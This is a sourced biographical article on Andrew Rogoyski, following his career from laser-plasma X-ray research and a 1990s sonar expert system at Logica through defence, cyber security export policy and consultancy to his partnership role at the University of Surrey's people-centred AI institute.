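# Andrew Rogoyski: career in UK technology, role at the University of Surrey and public commentary on AI

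## From laser physics to early AI at Logica

Andrew Rogoyski is a British physicist and technology executive. He is director of innovation and partnerships at the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, a University of Surrey body that links AI research across faculties. He previously worked for about 30 years in defence, space, consultancy and cyber security firms. Journalists often quote him on AI. His career is on record mostly because Archives of IT, a charity that collects the history of British computing, interviewed him at length.

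The transcript, Archives of IT's *Andrew Rogoyski* (2023), dates from 30 March 2023. The charity started in 2015 and records interviews with leading members of the industry, according to The National Archives. The interview is friendly, and the interviewer, Richard Sharpe, introduces Rogoyski as an inspiration and seldom presses him on a date or a claim. Rogoyski also wrote the next fullest source, the University of Surrey's *Andrew Rogoyski*, a first-person staff profile with a list of publications. The remaining sources are a few trade press items and short speaker biographies, such as AXSChat's *Andrew Rogoyski* (2023) and the contributor note at Polytechnique Insights. The biographies share enough phrases that they probably go back to one text. So most of the story is his own account. The early years are easier to check than the later ones, because he was publishing papers at the time.

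### The X-ray source

Rogoyski began studying astrophysics at Queen Elizabeth College in Kensington. Within about a year, as he remembers it, the college merged into King's College London, and he took both his first degree and his doctorate at King's. He had learned to program as a teenager. His school's computing club sent punched cards away for processing, and a week could pass before he found out he had made a mistake.

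His doctoral thesis was titled "Characterisation and Optimisation of a Laser-Generated Plasma Source of Soft X-rays". Soft X-rays have longer wavelengths than the X-rays of a hospital scanner and penetrate less. To make them, a researcher focuses a short, intense laser pulse onto a solid target in a vacuum chamber, because air absorbs soft X-rays. The pulse heats the spot so fast that the surface vaporises and its atoms lose electrons, forming a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. The plasma emits radiation, some of it as soft X-rays.

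The two main uses he had in mind were microscopy of biological specimens and chip lithography, in which radiation prints a circuit pattern onto a coated wafer and shorter wavelengths can print finer detail. He told Archives of IT that this work then needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator such as the national one at Daresbury, and that the aim was a source that would fit in an ordinary laboratory. Even so, his laser took up half the room.

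Two papers from 1988 support his account. *Characterisation And Optimisation Of A Laser Generated Plasma Source* (Rogoyski, Charalambous and colleagues, 1988) describes a laser that fired half-joule pulses, each lasting eight billionths of a second, twenty times a second. Its power averaged ten watts but reached about 60 megawatts during each pulse. The plasma produced X-rays with wavelengths of roughly 4 to 6 nanometres, which the team used to copy details as small as 70 nanometres from test specimens. Commercial chips of the late 1980s had features of around a thousand nanometres, so chip makers had reason to be interested, though copying a test specimen is far from making a working chip.

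The biological work was less advanced. In *Characterization and optimization of a laser generated plasma source*, Rogoyski, Charalambous and colleagues (1988) tried carbon, copper and aluminium targets. They measured how the X-rays were distributed by angle, and how the output changed with the focus of the laser and with the craters the pulses left in the target. They wanted X-rays in the "water window", a band between about 2.3 and 4.4 nanometres where water is fairly transparent and carbon is not, so that a wet cell shows up with natural contrast. The wavelengths in the other paper only just reach into that band. The team described both sets of measurements as preliminary. Alan Michette, who supervised the doctorate, co-authored both papers.

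Rogoyski persuaded Michette to buy a BBC Micro, a cheap British home computer with a port for connecting other equipment, and used it to run the experiments. He wrote assembly code, low-level instructions for the processor, to drive the motors, read the sensors and fire the laser. He enjoyed seeing a programming mistake make something physical go wrong.

The second use was simulation. He worked on hydrocodes, programs that treat a plasma as a moving fluid and add the electrical forces between its particles, and ran them on the Cray supercomputer at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, a national research laboratory in Oxfordshire. *MED101* (Rodgers, Rose and Rogoyski, 1989) is the user guide to one such program. It covers running the program on Rutherford's IBM machine and on the Cray, along with three new graphics packages. The guide matches his 2023 account of this work, including the graphics.

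After his doctorate he stayed on at Rutherford. Future Towns' *Andrew Rogoyski* gives his title as postdoctoral fellow. Neither he nor his biographers give dates for this period, and the catalogue entry for Rodgers and colleagues still lists him under King's in 1989. A grant held by Geoff Pert, a plasma physicist at York, funded him for a year or two. He worked on inertial confinement fusion, which uses lasers to crush and heat a pellet of fuel, and on X-ray lasers, which had American funding because of the Reagan administration's "Star Wars" missile defence programme.

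An X-ray laser uses a plasma as its amplifier. A conventional laser turns a strip of metal into a long, thin plasma full of excited ions, and X-rays travelling along it grow stronger by taking energy from those ions. Rogoyski's publication list at the University of Surrey includes a 1990 paper on amplification in "Ne-like Germanium", meaning germanium atoms stripped down to ten electrons, the same number as neon.

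The same list includes "A Simple Method for Pulse-Shortening of x-Ray Lasers", published in *Applied Physics Letters* in 1990. It is almost certainly the paper he described to Archives of IT as one of his last acts at Rutherford. He had the idea over morning coffee with a colleague, Steve Rose, and they wrote it up in two pages for the journal that would print it fastest. He said other researchers cited it quite often, but he is the only source for that claim.

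By then most of the people he had done his doctorate with were leaving for banks in the City of London. He felt rather alone as the only one still in research, and in 1990 he gave in and joined industry on the strength of his programming skills.

### The sonar expert system

The company was Logica, a British systems development firm that did contract research for the Ministry of Defence's laboratories as well as commercial work. He remembers it as "beard and sandals", with colleagues building speech recognisers and other early AI programs. Much of his own work was on passive sonar, and he says he still cannot discuss some of it.

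Passive sonar means listening for ships and submarines without sending out a ping. A June 1993 article by Rogoyski and James in *Data Processing in Passive Sonar Systems* is the best guide to what he was doing, because he co-wrote it while the work was under way. A computer samples the underwater sound for a set time and splits it into its component frequencies. It draws the result as one row of a picture, brighter where the sound is stronger, and stacks the next row on top. Background noise appears as speckle, and the steady hum of machinery appears as a vertical line. A sonar operator on watch looks for these lines, follows them and works out what kind of vessel made them.

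The navy wanted to automate part of this job because its next sonars would have longer arrays of sensors and would pick up sounds from further away and in more directions. Rogoyski and James accepted that a person was better than a machine at finding real vessels without raising false alarms. But a person gets tired and can only look at a limited amount of data, so a machine would do better once there was enough data to search.

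Logica built an expert system for the last step, naming the vessel. An expert system is a program that reasons with rules taken from human specialists and can show the steps behind its conclusion. The article calls this one SoCS, short for sonar classification system. Rogoyski did not name the system he described in 2023, but it was very probably SoCS, since the purpose and method match.

The builders interviewed expert sonar analysts at length and turned their answers into rules and tasks. They also added a database of vessels and their characteristics. An inference engine applied the rules to the incoming data, while a scheduler managed the order of the tasks. As a hypothetical example, one rule might group three tones because their frequencies are all multiples of the same number. Another might treat that number as the speed of a propeller shaft, and a third might eliminate every vessel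 in the database whose shaft cannot turn that fast. The system also stored some measurements as words. If an analyst only cared whether a signal was weak or strong, the system needed only those two categories.

An operator could open any stage and check the rule and the decision. In his interview, Rogoyski remembered a screen of text showing how the machine had reached its conclusion and what had triggered each step. He also said that the team built the system as a series of prototypes, wrote it in Lisp, a programming language then popular in AI because it handles symbols easily, and ran it with a special-purpose processor from Symbolics. The article does not mention these details.

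Rogoyski and James thought the system was probably the most sophisticated and successful passive sonar classifier yet developed in the UK, but Rogoyski worked for the company that made it and James had worked for the agency that paid for it. They were writing before the assessment trials, and they conceded that no fully automatic classifier had beaten a human expert. Rogoyski mentioned no trial results in 2023, so while there is decent evidence that the system existed and worked in the way he says, there is none about how it performed at sea. His own contribution is also hard to determine. He says "we built", and according to his profile, he led a group in signal and image processing.

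Logica's researchers were also trying neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights instead of following written rules. To learn what a submarine sounds like, a network is given examples, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer. The networks Rogoyski remembers had two or three hidden layers and a few dozen neurons, the simple units that the weights connect, yet they took hours or days to train.

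Rogoyski and James reported that networks did badly at spotting faint signals but better at sorting lines that another program had already found into types such as stable or oscillating. In one preliminary test at Logica, a network that weeded out false tracks did twice as well as the earlier, hand-tuned method. A network's advantage in identifying vessels was that it could recognise an incomplete or slightly altered pattern, but it needed many recordings to learn from, and recordings of submarines are scarce and secret.

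The larger difficulty was finding out why a network had misidentified a vessel. An operator could trace the expert system's reasoning back to the rule that had misfired, but a network has only weights, and no single weight stands for anything an analyst would recognise. This is the black box problem, in which people can see a system's inputs and outputs but cannot explain how one led to the other. Rogoyski and James wrote that it was often very hard to understand why a network had failed to recognise a pattern, and they expected navies to prefer systems that an operator could supervise to any "black box".

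That phrase appeared in a 1993 article. Thirty years later, Rogoyski made the same complaint to Archives of IT about large language models, the much bigger networks behind ChatGPT, using mortgage decisions and self-driving cars as examples. The article shows that he already held this view in 1993 and did not add it to his past later to suit the news.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on maintenance. In 2023 Rogoyski blamed it for the demise of expert systems. He said that human experts keep learning, new cases arise, and each change to the rules takes more of the experts' expensive time. In 1993 he and James had counted maintenance as an advantage of the approach, because the information a system needs to handle uncertainty was often simpler to maintain in a knowledge-based system than in the alternatives.

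Both can be true. Rules may be easier to maintain than a neural network or fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth instead of yes and no) and still cost too much. But the earlier article contains no warning about the cost. It described a newly finished system, so nobody had yet had to maintain it for long. His later view seems to be hindsight about the whole field. It may well be right, but it is weak evidence about what happened to this particular system.

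He describes the slump that followed as his first AI winter, a period when funding and interest in AI collapse after disappointed expectations. Sharpe reminded him of an earlier one in Britain, after the critical Lighthill report of the early 1970s. The speaker biographies say he joined Logica "at the height of the early AI boom". By his own account, he arrived in time to build one substantial expert system before the approach went out of favour.

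### Management and departure

The research continued under other names. Rogoyski was good at running teams and took charge of a business unit called Surveillance Systems, whose work ranged from sonar to infrared imaging. His papers from 1996 and 1997 fit this work, covering artificial test data for passive sonar and target recognition in infrared images. A manager of his was sure that email would never catch on. One of his staff left a computer exploring the early web over a weekend and came back to a list of several hundred servers.

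He says he managed by staying close to the technical work, so that his engineers could see he understood it. His University of Surrey profile gives his last Logica job as Operations Director of the Space & Defence Division, and according to AXSChat he left Logica for a space consultancy after a decade. But he told Archives of IT that after ten years in defence and space he spent one more year at Logica, running its retail banking unit. Colleagues there liked the discipline he brought from government work, but he ended up making a lot of people redundant and did not enjoy it. He volunteered this episode in the interview after leaving it out of his profile, which is some reason to trust the longer account.

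He gave two reasons for leaving Logica after about eleven years. He wanted technology to have a purpose he could point to, such as keeping people safe, and he could not find one in financial services. Logica had also grown enormously into a mainstream IT services company, and it no longer focused on the odd scientific problems that had attracted him. ESYS, a space consultancy of about thirty people in Guildford, approached him about becoming its next managing director, and he took the job.

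## Space companies, consultancies and government cyber security

Between leaving Logica and joining the University of Surrey, Rogoyski held seven posts in about nineteen years, plus a secondment to the Cabinet Office. Few sources date them. The best guide is a list that Richard Sharpe read out during the Archives of IT interview, which gives three years at ESYS, two at QinetiQ, four at Charteris, then Defence Strategy and Solutions from 2010 to 2011. Counting forward from the end of his eleven years at Logica, this suggests that he joined ESYS in about 2001, QinetiQ in about 2004 and Charteris in about 2006, which is consistent with the next move in 2010. Rogoyski corrected only one of the lengths, saying that he spent nearly two years at Defence Strategy and Solutions rather than one.

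Sharpe asked Rogoyski why he had changed companies so often. He said some people thought three years was the ideal time to spend at a company, then gave a different reason for each departure.

### ESYS and QinetiQ

ESYS advised clients such as the European Commission and the European Space Agency. Its projects included science missions to Jupiter and the use of mobile phones on passenger aircraft. Rogoyski's University of Surrey profile lists a July 2003 article in *IEEE Communications Magazine* on aeronautical communications "for personal and multimedia services", which probably came out of the phone work.

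He also learned that attitudes to contracts varied across Europe. Italian partners would settle things with a handshake, while he wanted them in writing. German partners might reprimand ESYS severely for missing a clause in the small print, even when he thought the work was good.

He does not say whether he became managing director there, as planned. After about three years the firm's market weakened, and QinetiQ approached him about running part of its space business. QinetiQ was the larger part of the Ministry of Defence's old research agency, which the government had turned into a company and was selling off. He had enjoyed consultancy, but he missed hard science and real equipment. STFC's *QinetiQ Farnborough*, written later, describes the space business as building small satellites and specialising in electric propulsion, which uses electricity to power a spacecraft's thrusters. According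 to AXSChat, the division was applying early AI techniques to satellite images when he was there, though he did not mention this to Archives of IT.

Two weeks after he arrived, the managing director who had recruited him resigned to go to Nottingham University. Rogoyski put himself forward for the job and got it. He ran an organisation full of former civil servants, many of whom had expected to be government scientists for life and had not wanted privatisation. The Carlyle Group, the American private equity firm that had invested in QinetiQ, sat above him and had what he calls a "relentless drive" to make the company commercial.

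He left after about two years. He said his view of how to manage people and the company's management culture had become very different, and "we went our separate ways". It is unclear from this whether he resigned or the company asked him to go, and there is no account from QinetiQ. Later in the interview, when Sharpe asked about his biggest mistake, he said he had run into trouble a couple of times by trying to do right by his staff instead of making a hard-nosed business decision. He did not name the companies, but QinetiQ seems a likely candidate.

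### Charteris and failed IT projects

Charteris was a consultancy of about a hundred people that specialised in delivering large technology systems. Part of it worked with Microsoft products. The rest included a group of very experienced people, several from Logica, whom the firm hired out as programme managers, strategists and expert witnesses. Rogoyski ran the government business, whose clients included the Home Office and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. He began working on cyber security policy there.

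The firm also advised on IT contracts that had gone wrong. The parties settled most of these disputes before they reached court, but BSkyB v EDS did reach court. Two of Rogoyski's experts worked on that case. He was not an expert witness himself, and he did not say which side they advised.

The broadcaster Sky had hired the American IT firm EDS to build a customer relationship system for its call centres under a £54 million contract. Sky sued in 2004. According to Brick Court Chambers, the system did not go live until March 2006, and the trial began in autumn 2007 and took up an entire court year. The judge ruled on 26 January 2010. SCL reported in *EDS found liable to pay Sky damages for fraud* (2010) that Sky won on one claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, one of negligent misrepresentation, and breach of contract. According to Out-Law (2010), the successful fraud claim, one of five,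 concerned EDS's promise to deliver on time.

The contract capped damages at £30 million, but CMS's *Sow the wind reap the whirlwind* explains that the cap did not apply to fraudulent misrepresentation, so that single finding of fraud exposed EDS to much larger damages. EDS settled on 7 June 2010 for £318 million, nearly six times the value of the contract. Rogoyski's recollection that it was one of the largest settlements in the field is therefore at least plausible.

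When Sharpe asked why big systems fail so often, Rogoyski's main answer was that the client and supplier come to have different ideas of what they are building. The client writes down its requirements at the start, and the supplier spends years and many millions of pounds meeting them before everyone finds out that the requirements were wrong. He did not think the client was necessarily careless, because it is very hard to specify a complex system before anybody has seen it working with real users and data. The supplier's job is to keep checking with the client as it builds, and to put each change into the contract.

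He thought companies were better at making these corrections than government. Spending rules and a low tolerance for risk push departments towards enormous, onerous contracts and waterfall development, in which each stage finishes before the next begins. A supplier can then meet all the contract's requirements but deliver the wrong system.

He proposed building prototypes instead, an approach he had first seen work on Logica's sonar expert system. A rough early version shows users what they will get while it is still easy to change. The team can throw away parts that fail, and can solve the hardest problems separately before joining everything. He compared this to aircraft and spacecraft engineering, where nobody expects the first complete assembly to be perfect. Spacecraft engineers begin with models of basics such as heat and energy use, and work up to the whole machine.

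This is close to the standard argument for agile software development, and he didn't claim to have invented it. He had seen many failures from the inside, but dispute work involves projects that went badly, so it can't show how often fixed requirements work well. BSkyB v EDS also doesn't fit his argument well, because the successful fraud claim was about a dishonest promise on timing, and a prototype would not have made the bid honest. The case fits better with another of his complaints, that engineers deliver something different from what the salesman promised.

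### From Defence Strategy and Solutions to Roke

Another consultancy, Defence Strategy and Solutions, recruited him from Charteris in 2010. It did similar work, including advising parts of government that were becoming worried about cyber security. But the defence industry was shrinking, and the firm lost its main client and could not find others to replace it. It folded fifteen to eighteen months after he joined, by his estimate. He told Sharpe that he had worked for three small companies and none of them still existed.

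In 2008, while at Charteris, he created the Cyber Security Group at Intellect, the trade body now called techUK, to give suppliers a way to discuss policy with government. Shephard Media's *Defence IT 2011* (2011) reported a speech he gave as the group's chairman and as a partner of Defence Strategy and Solutions. He said buyers still tended to negotiate security away, although attackers were now very sophisticated organisations and no longer just amateur hackers. He said these attackers wanted information rather than disruption, so their victims might never know about them. He also said government should look beyond military systems, and warned that banking and similar sectors were drawing young engineers away.

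Intellect gave him its Outstanding Achievement Award in 2012 for chairing the group. Roke, his employer by then, announced the award on 3 April and said that only four senior industry figures had received one (Roke, 2012). David Callaghan, Intellect's president, credited him with much of the group's success and with helping to form a "Virtual Task Force". Roke had an incentive to play up the award. According to its release, several government departments consulted him on how to work with industry, and he sat on the RISC Council, another body linking security suppliers with government. He does not appear to have given evidence to a parliamentary committee in these years.

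Rogoyski was working for Roke when he was seconded to the Cabinet Office. He told Archives of IT that he had "two bites of Roke" and that the secondment fell within the first. The release confirms this order, since Roke was already calling him its Security Sector Leader in April 2012. His university profile goes straight from Defence Strategy and Solutions to the Cabinet Office and mentions Roke only as the job he took after CGI. That order makes less sense, because a secondment needs an employer and Defence Strategy and Solutions had folded.

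Roke Manor Research is an electronics research company in Romsey, Hampshire. In 2012 it had 450 staff and belonged to the defence manufacturer Chemring. Rogoyski's job was to set the research team's direction and promote work on detecting and countering new kinds of cyber attack.

### The Cabinet Office and the export strategy

The government unit he joined, the Office of Cyber Security and Information Assurance (OCSIA), was part of the Cabinet Office. According to POST's *Cyber Security in the UK* (2011), a briefing from Parliament's science office, the government set it up in 2009 as the Office of Cyber Security and renamed it in 2010. OCSIA coordinated cyber security programmes across government and allocated the money for the national programme, but did not run the technical defences itself. GCHQ housed the centre that analysed threats, and its information security arm, CESG, advised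 departments on protecting their systems.

Rogoyski remembers a budget of "860 million, whatever it was", which matches the eventual total. The 2010 defence review allocated £650 million over four years, and in a later speech, the Ministry of Defence's *National Security Summit*, a defence minister announced another £210 million for a fifth year.

He described his role as a "proxy for industry" and a strategic consultant. The government had a practical reason to want one, because private companies operated around 80% of the country's critical infrastructure, according to POST. He considers the programme an example of good policy-making, with serious ministerial support and a scope that ranged from tax to healthcare. Before he arrived, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had recommended that the government clarify the powers and funding of OCSIA, the unit at the centre of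 the programme.

The largest piece of work he claims from this period is the UK's first cyber export strategy. UK Trade & Investment (UKTI), the department that helped British firms sell abroad, published it on 16 May 2013, according to Hunton's *UKTI Publishes Paper on UK Government's Approach to Cybersecurity Export Market* (2013). David Willetts, the universities and science minister, launched it. The interview transcript gives his name as "Marcus Willett's", apparently by mistake, and places the launch in the old war rooms in Westminster.

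The document is the UK Government's *Cyber Security*, subtitled "The UK's approach to exports". It put British cyber security exports at £805 million in 2011, about a third of all security exports. The United States took 31% of them and China 19%. UKTI chose the Gulf states, Brazil, India and Malaysia as its first priorities, because their markets were growing fast and their governments wanted to work with Britain. For 2013 it promised to:

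- research those markets and train embassy staff to spot opportunities in them;
- compile a catalogue of British suppliers;
- develop agreements between governments that could lead to sales;
- set up a group across departments to set priorities and track progress.

Rogoyski's name appears once in the strategy, in a footnote that credits "Andrew Rogoyski of Roke Manor Research" with the model the strategy uses to divide up the market. He adapted the model from one by the US Department of Defense. It has nine groups of technology at its centre, surrounded by services such as advice, training and system design. UKTI planned to use the model to organise its catalogue of suppliers.

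Rogoyski's claim to be the strategy's main author is probably true, though only he makes it. A footnote about one diagram does not prove that he wrote the whole document, but governments rarely name the officials who draft their strategies, and the foreword is by the trade minister, Lord Green, as one would expect. Some outside support comes from a trade press notice about his next job, *Andrew Rogoyski Named CGI UK Cyber Operations Director; Tim Gregory Comments*. In it, Mehta describes him as having worked for both OCSIA and UKTI, promoting British cyber services abroad.

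Rogoyski helped write the government's plan for promoting the cyber security industry's sales while employed by a company that sold cyber security, and he had chaired the industry's group at Intellect. Because of these ties, he is not a neutral judge of whether the strategy worked. None of the sources suggests anything improper, and the purpose of the secondment was to bring in someone with his background.

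### Did the strategy work?

"Really difficult to measure, but I think so," he told Sharpe. His reasons were that Britain had built an international profile in cyber security, some companies had done well, and people in computing now accepted the need to think about security. Only the companies' success has much to do with exports, and the growth in awareness had many other causes, including cyber attacks.

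The export figures are moderately encouraging. UKTI DSO's *UK Defence & Security Export Statistics for 2013* put cyber at around 40% of security exports, up from a third in 2011. The strategy came out in mid-2013, so it can't have had much to do with the rise. SecurityWorldMarket's *Government launches strategy to promote UK cyber security overseas* (2018) put cyber exports at £1.5 billion in 2016, which was short of the government's £2 billion target but 86% more than in 2011, or growth of about 13% a year. The strategy quoted forecasts of 6% to 11% annual growth in the world market, so British exporters appear to have done slightly better than the market.

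I would not put much weight on that comparison. In the same two sources, UKTI counted 2,380 British cyber security companies in 2013, while the government gave a figure of 800 in 2018. Since the industry did not lose two thirds of its companies while its exports nearly doubled, the government must have changed what it was counting, and it may have changed how it counted exports too. We also can't tell what firms would have sold without the strategy. In March 2018 the government replaced it with the Department for International Trade's *Cyber security export strategy*, which promised a new approach with more tailored help for overseas buyers.

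### Export controls on software

After the strategy, Rogoyski helped to draft what he calls the first export controls on cyber. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge may be sold abroad. He did not say which controls he worked on, but the timing fits those on intrusion software and internet surveillance systems that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 exporting countries, agreed in December 2013. "First" needs some qualification, because the export strategy noted that many existing controls already applied to cyber security.

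He remembers that officials who were used to "green boxes going across borders", meaning military equipment, struggled with the idea of controlling something digital. A radar set has to leave through a port, where someone can check it against its licence, but a supplier can send software from anywhere to anyone in seconds and still have the original. The supplier can also keep the software on its own computers and let a foreign customer use it over the internet, so there may be no delivery to stop.

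Deciding which products to control is also hard. Licensing normally works from a list of controlled items, and *Cyber Export Guidance*, a 2014 Foreign Office case study, acknowledged that many cyber products were not on it. Companies use these products to monitor their networks, analyse behaviour and block harmful content, and police in Britain use them lawfully. A government with less regard for human rights can use the same functions to watch journalists and activists or to censor them.

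Rogoyski's example was social media profiling, which companies had developed for purely commercial reasons but states could use for oppression. A program that finds the most influential people discussing a brand could also find the most influential people discussing a protest. A control broad enough to cover the second use would also cover the marketing product, so the government has to judge the customer as well as the technology.

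Rogoyski's export strategy also promoted some of the technologies whose misuse he later described. It listed social media analytics among Britain's strengths, along with deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as it passes through a network. It gave "sophisticated government intelligence-gathering systems" as an example of a business opportunity and put the Gulf states first among its priority markets. The UK Government wrote in the same document that nobody should facilitate an export where there was a clear risk of human rights violations. It expected companies to check for this risk but was still preparing guidance on how to do so.

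The FCO produced the guidance with techUK and the Institute for Human Rights and Business, and it came out on 26 November 2014. Its 35 pages covered the harm that particular products could do, how to assess a country and a business partner, and how to reduce the risk. It was advice, so a company still did not need a licence to sell an unlisted product. The FCO's account does not mention Rogoyski, who had probably left government by then.

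### CGI and the return to Roke

He then joined CGI, a Canadian IT services company. CGI had bought Logica in 2012, so he was in a sense returning to his old firm, although he does not mention this in his profile. CGI does not come up in the interview.

Mehta cites a Computerworld UK report of 14 January for the appointment but gives no year. It was most likely 2014. The export strategy still listed Rogoyski at Roke in May 2013, and three years at Roke, the length Sharpe gave, would also end in about 2014. But a 2014 start is hard to reconcile with the two years he remembers at the Cabinet Office, because Roke's release of April 2012 describes him as busy in Romsey and does not mention a secondment. Either he was rounding up, or he started at CGI in January 2015.

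Sources also differ on his title. Mehta calls him "director of cybersecurity services" in the text and "Cyber Operations Director" in the headline, while CGI called him "Head of UK Cyber Security". His slides in *Cyber Incident* (Rogoyski, 2016) give "VP Cyber Services UK", and his profile gives "Vice President of a new UK cyber business". These are probably all the same job, with vice president as his rank and the other titles describing what he ran. Mehta says the job involved overseeing CGI's cyber security products and services for British government and commercial customers.

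The slides give some idea of how he explained the subject to clients. They describe a cyber attack on an invented high street retailer, BrandStretcher plc, which has more than 10,000 staff and a new online shop. The example was meant to show what an organisation might have to go through and what help it could get to prepare. According to AXSChat, CGI was using AI methods to detect threats at the time.

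After what he calls "several successful years", he returned to Roke as innovation director. He does not date the move, but it must have come between the 2016 slides and his arrival at Surrey in 2020. AXSChat says he developed products and services using AI there, but does not name any. He has not publicly explained why he left CGI or why he left Roke the second time.

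## The move to the University of Surrey and his advisory roles

Rogoyski left Roke for the University of Surrey in 2020 or possibly early 2021. The AI institute he later joined did not exist yet. When Surrey Research Park, a business park with close links to the university, interviewed him soon after he arrived, he was heading industry partnerships in AI, 5G and 6G mobile networks, and cyber security. He was also going to work with companies on the park, mainly on funding opportunities.

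He told the park that 2020 had been "a time of challenge and change" for many people, and that he wanted to do something different and "give back". He had always thought education mattered. He liked the university's leadership and its interest in working with industry, and he mentioned the half-hour train to London. He wanted to connect researchers with companies that could make money from their ideas, since he understood the pressures on both. The park was introducing him to its tenants, so it had little reason to ask difficult questions.

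In the Archives of IT interview, Richard Sharpe said that Rogoyski had joined "the AI Institute" in 2020, and Rogoyski did not correct him. But Surrey Research Park (2021) reported on 28 October 2021 that the university "is launching" the institute, and it launched in November. Sharpe seems to have confused joining the university with joining the institute. Rogoyski may have helped to plan the institute before it opened, though he has not said so.

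He had his present title by March 2023, when Sharpe introduced him with it. He probably took it when the institute launched or soon afterwards, because his university profile describes the institute as "new", as the university's press office still did in February 2022.

### The Surrey institute

According to the University of Surrey's *Surrey Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence (PAI)*, the Duke of Kent, then the university's chancellor, hosted a reception at St James's Palace to launch the institute. The government had published a ten-year national AI strategy two months earlier, and the university presented the institute as a timely response to it.

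The institute grew out of the Centre for Vision, Speech and Signal Processing, where Surrey researchers had worked on AI for more than three decades. Adrian Hilton directs that centre and is also the institute's founding director. The institute's new aim was to connect the centre's specialists with people elsewhere in the university who had problems that AI might help solve.

The choice of co-directors reflects this. University of Surrey's *People*, the institute's staff page, lists three:

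- Sabine Braun, a professor of translation studies, directs a centre that studies how people and machines can work together in translation and interpreting.
- Yi-Zhe Song leads a computer vision group and set up the university's master's degree in AI.
- Joaquin Prada, an epidemiologist, builds mathematical models of infectious diseases, especially neglected tropical diseases and those that pass between animals and people.

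Together they cover arts, engineering and health, the three faculties the institute is supposed to link. The academic staff also include lecturers in AI regulation and financial technology, and a professor who works on AI in human and veterinary healthcare.

"People-centred" is harder to define. In University of Surrey's *Surrey named among the first-ever successful applicants* (2022), it means using AI to add to what people can do, while keeping inclusion, transparency and fairness central. In University of Surrey's *make AI part of the answer*, Hilton explains that researchers have spent years learning how to build AI and should now start from the human side. Few universities would argue for the opposite, and neither statement gives a way to tell whether a project is people-centred.

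In translation, for example, the idea could lead to a different program. A purely technical project might measure how closely a program's output matches a human translator's, while Braun's centre studies how the interpreter and the program should share the work. Rogoyski told Sharpe that he wanted developers to design AI for neurodivergent people and people with accessibility problems, as well as for different sexes and ethnic groups, so that it would benefit everyone.

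The institute's first outside award came in February 2022, when Surrey was one of 24 universities to receive up to £25,000 each from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The money was for building links between researchers, not for a research programme.

### What his job covers

The staff page lists Rogoyski as Director of Partnerships and Innovation, though he usually gives his title as Director of Innovation and Partnerships. He is responsible for relationships with outside organisations, knowledge exchange (moving ideas between researchers and the people who might use them), intellectual property and business incubation (helping new companies through their early stages).

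If a Surrey researcher writes a program that finds signs of disease in medical scans, somebody has to find a hospital or company willing to try it and agree with them who will own any joint improvements. If the program works, the university can license it to an existing firm or help the researcher start a new one. The person arranging this must understand the program well enough not to promise a partner something it cannot do, even if they didn't write it. Rogoyski's background suits the job because he had spent years watching IT projects fail for similar reasons.

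Rogoyski told Sharpe about a Surrey colleague who was trying to patent packaging designed by software, with the software named as an inventor. He saw the application as a way of showing that intellectual property law was inadequate for "the age of creative machines", and did not think it was vexatious.

This is a leadership and partnership post, not a professorship in AI research. The staff page lists him under "Strategy and Innovation" with Elizabeth James, who runs the institute's strategy and operations, and lists about thirty academics separately. His profile also links him to the vision and speech centre and the Surrey Centre for Cyber Security, but these links are consistent with the partnership job he was first hired to do.

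His publications also suggest that he is not an AI researcher. Apart from the Thailand report described below, the most recent item on his profile is a 2006 paper in *Acta Astronautica* on an instrument called a Wide Area Microprobe Analyser. His doctorate is in laser physics, but someone who sees "Dr" next to the institute's name could easily take him for an AI researcher. He did work on AI at Logica in the 1990s, and he now works with AI researchers every day.

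### Thailand and small businesses

The Thailand report is the most substantial piece of writing on his profile from his time at Surrey. It assesses how the country uses AI and recommends next steps in regulation and standards, data sharing and management, and skills. The client was probably Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which is responsible for digital transactions. The abstract does not name a client, but most of the advice is about what ETDA should do.

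The report recommends that ETDA lead the development of AI infrastructure and standards, teach the public about AI, and set up ways of governing it. It also recommends that Thailand refine its AI regulations, manage data better, improve its education and research facilities, retrain workers, and collaborate more at home and abroad. The abstract concludes that Thailand is "poised to emerge as a frontrunner" in AI if it does all this.

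That conclusion is optimistic, and a consultant could give most of the same advice to almost any country. The abstract does not rank the recommendations or estimate their cost, both of which a government agency with a limited budget would need. It also does not identify which parts Rogoyski wrote. The report is policy advice, much closer to his consultancy and Cabinet Office work than to the institute's technical research.

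Rogoyski is the AI ambassador for Surrey and Berkshire at the Institute of Directors (IoD), a membership body for business leaders. He wrote a short guide for small firms, *In support of the IoD Surrey and Berkshire event*, before a conference on how universities and industry could help them with AI. He advises owners to start by trying at least one well-known chatbot themselves, such as Google's, OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and to find out what it does well and badly before planning anything.

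He then gives them sixteen questions. Some are about whether the firm needs AI at all, and whether it has unusual data it could use to adapt a system to its business. Others are about what to tell customers who distrust AI and employees who worry about their jobs. He asks how a firm will estimate its costs when AI suppliers keep changing their prices, and whether it has a "shadow AI" problem, meaning staff already rely on AI tools without the firm's knowledge. He also asks how the system will provide explanations to managers, regulators and customers, a concern he has had since his sonar work.

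These are sensible questions, but he does not answer any of them. The one about shadow AI is probably the most useful, because a firm can have that problem without ever deciding to use AI. A company with ten employees may not have anyone who can assess its suppliers' use of AI or plan its future workforce. It would presumably need help from the conference or somebody like Rogoyski, and he may well have intended the questions to encourage firms to seek that help.

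Other projects fit his job description, but his part in them is unclear. Business Surrey made an introductory AI course of four videos with experts from the university. One video is called "People-centred AI", but the announcement does not name the experts. In September 2024 Rogoyski was listed as a speaker at IBC, a broadcasting trade show, in a session on AI4ME, a project on personalised media. The project uses object-based media, which keeps parts of a programme such as speech, music and graphics separate so that software can assemble them differently for each viewer. Speaking about the project fits his partnership role and does not mean that he did the research.

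He also told Sharpe about work with companies and local government in Surrey on why girls turn away from technology careers, often before their teens. In his experience, it was not unusual for women to make up only 15% of a technology company's staff, which he called a huge waste of talent. The work was still going on in March 2023, and he had no findings to report.

### The university as a business

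Near the end of the interview, Sharpe suggested that universities were putting profit before learning and turning students into customers. Rogoyski largely agreed. After 30 years in industry, he found it fascinating to look at a university as a business. He said many of his colleagues didn't see it that way because they had never had to. "We are a business," he told Sharpe, and said most of the income came from student fees, accommodation and so on. He gave no figures, but if he is right, the company partnerships he works on bring in a much smaller share.

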